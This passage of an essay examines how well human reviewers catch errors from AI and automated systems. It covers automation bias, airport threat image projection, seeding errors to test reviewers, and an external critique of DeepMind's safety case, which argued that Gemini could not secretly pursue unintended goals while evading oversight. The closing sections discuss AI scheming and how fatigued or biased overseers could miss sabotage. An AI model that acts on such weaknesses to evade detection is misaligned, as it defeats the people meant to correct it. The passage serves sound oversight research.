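It isn't clear that what Benk and Miller call a hidden bias did any harm. People without AI were already reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a small push the other way may have prevented about as many mistakes as it caused. The criterion applies to people's judgments about the puzzle, not about the AI, so the result doesn't show how willing they were to reject the AI's mistakes. A fourth group, which explored the evidence without a recommendation, kept roughly the same criterion as people without AI. This group took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation, so reviewers who are short of time would find this protection hard to use.

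A warning about automation bias may likewise change only the reviewers' criterion. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act may give providers a reason to encourage reviewers to correct too much rather than too little.

Signal detection theory alone can't identify which limit binds. If group B, for lack of time, read only half of its cases and approved the rest unread, it would catch 30% of errors and reject 5% of correct outputs. Its d′ would fall to 1.12, even though its reviewers were still as able to see errors in the cases they read. The factorial test could reveal that time was the cause, because extra time would restore the earlier d′.

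### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have long seeded errors into real work. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was fictional. The idea predates its use at airports. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes the psychologist Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

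In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many projected threats a screener has to see for the score to be reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. In the first half-year, 93 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups.

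An employer needs a much better measure before it retrains or penalises someone. The standard formula for the effect of collecting k times as much data is

new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where r is the original reliability. Going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many projected threats, and the researchers' estimate for the first half-year was indeed 357. By the last half-year it had risen to 728, and no screener had seen that many. Screeners had become so good at finding the projected threats that their scores were bunched near the top. They may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images.

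The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, so the researchers could check the scores against 1,184 covert tests. Screeners found the item in 79% of them. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Scores on projected threats therefore identify the better screeners reasonably well, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would find. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who detects 90% of projected threats to detect 90% of real ones.

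Some projected threats are easy to spot because they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images, and 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with one added to a bag. Screeners may learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons.

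Projected threats can also show when attention fails. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' detection of these threats dropped after ten minutes when the workload was high. Projected threats are less useful for measuring deference, because the screeners in Buser's study had no automated help with finding explosives. A test of deference has to present the seeded error as endorsed by the AI.

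### Where the measurements go wrong

Setting a target for the override rate will probably increase overrides, but reviewers can meet the target by changing a few words or rejecting harmless cases. The rate is more useful for spotting reviewers who never reject anything.

Review times are hard to interpret, though they are easy to log. A case may stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer answers email, and a reviewer may be fast because of expertise. Only extremely short times, like those reported at Cigna, are conclusive on their own. For cases that wait in a queue, Pistillo and colleagues suggest timing three stages: from the AI's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix. If the time from flag to review keeps growing, reviewers are probably overloaded, but faster review may only mean they have started to skim.

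Seeded errors measure the catch rate most directly, but good ones are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first version failed, and the later one deleted some important passages and altered others. Omissions are a realistic error in AI output too.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, used a more careful design that would also work for testing human reviewers. Each paper had three altered copies, with four errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant, and one clean copy. The clean copy showed how often reviewers objected to work with no planted errors. Airports usually lack an equivalent of the clean copy. Buser's team had no usable false alarm rate because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid.

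Seeding can keep reviewers alert, so the catch rate may drop if the organisation stops seeding. Reviewers may also behave differently if they suspect a test. It helps to replace the seeded errors regularly and to compare their catch rate with the rate for real errors that come to light later.

AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. They propose seeding flaws, such as a hidden back door in a code change, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. They would also seed flawed proposals into the decisions that companies reserve for humans, such as whether to deploy a model. These would be much harder to disguise, because a company makes few such decisions and senior staff discuss them at length.

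### A safety case that relied on oversight

Companies may also depend on human review when they argue that a model is safe. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. One premise was that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. To cause such harm, a model under similar oversight would therefore have to be as good as the best humans at avoiding detection, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini wasn't.

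Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument from outside the company for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found little evidence for the premise about employees and offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

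These accidents cast doubt on the premise because one bad change got past ordinary controls and did enormous damage. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, so they don't show how well oversight would stop deliberate sabotage.

The reviewers also objected that the safety case doesn't specify what the oversight consists of. They doubted that an AI is enough like an employee for the comparison to work, because it can act faster, produce more than people can realistically review, and repeat the same mistake in many places at once. They also said that the human overseers may be short of time, tired of alerts, biased towards the machine or manipulated by its output. These problems include limits of both attention and independence, but the reviewers had no data on how serious any of them was at Google.

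Their conclusions warrant some caution. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, had little contact with DeepMind, and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it only as research. DeepMind had itself identified some of the weaknesses in its reliance on oversight.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to protect their own independence by reading the safety case and noting concerns separately before they discussed it. They recommend that outside reviewers assess the risks and the weakest parts of an argument before reading the developer's view of them, which is judgment-first review applied to a document. They didn't test whether working this way helped them find more problems. A company could answer their doubts about oversight more directly by seeding harmful changes into its own review process and publishing how many its staff caught.
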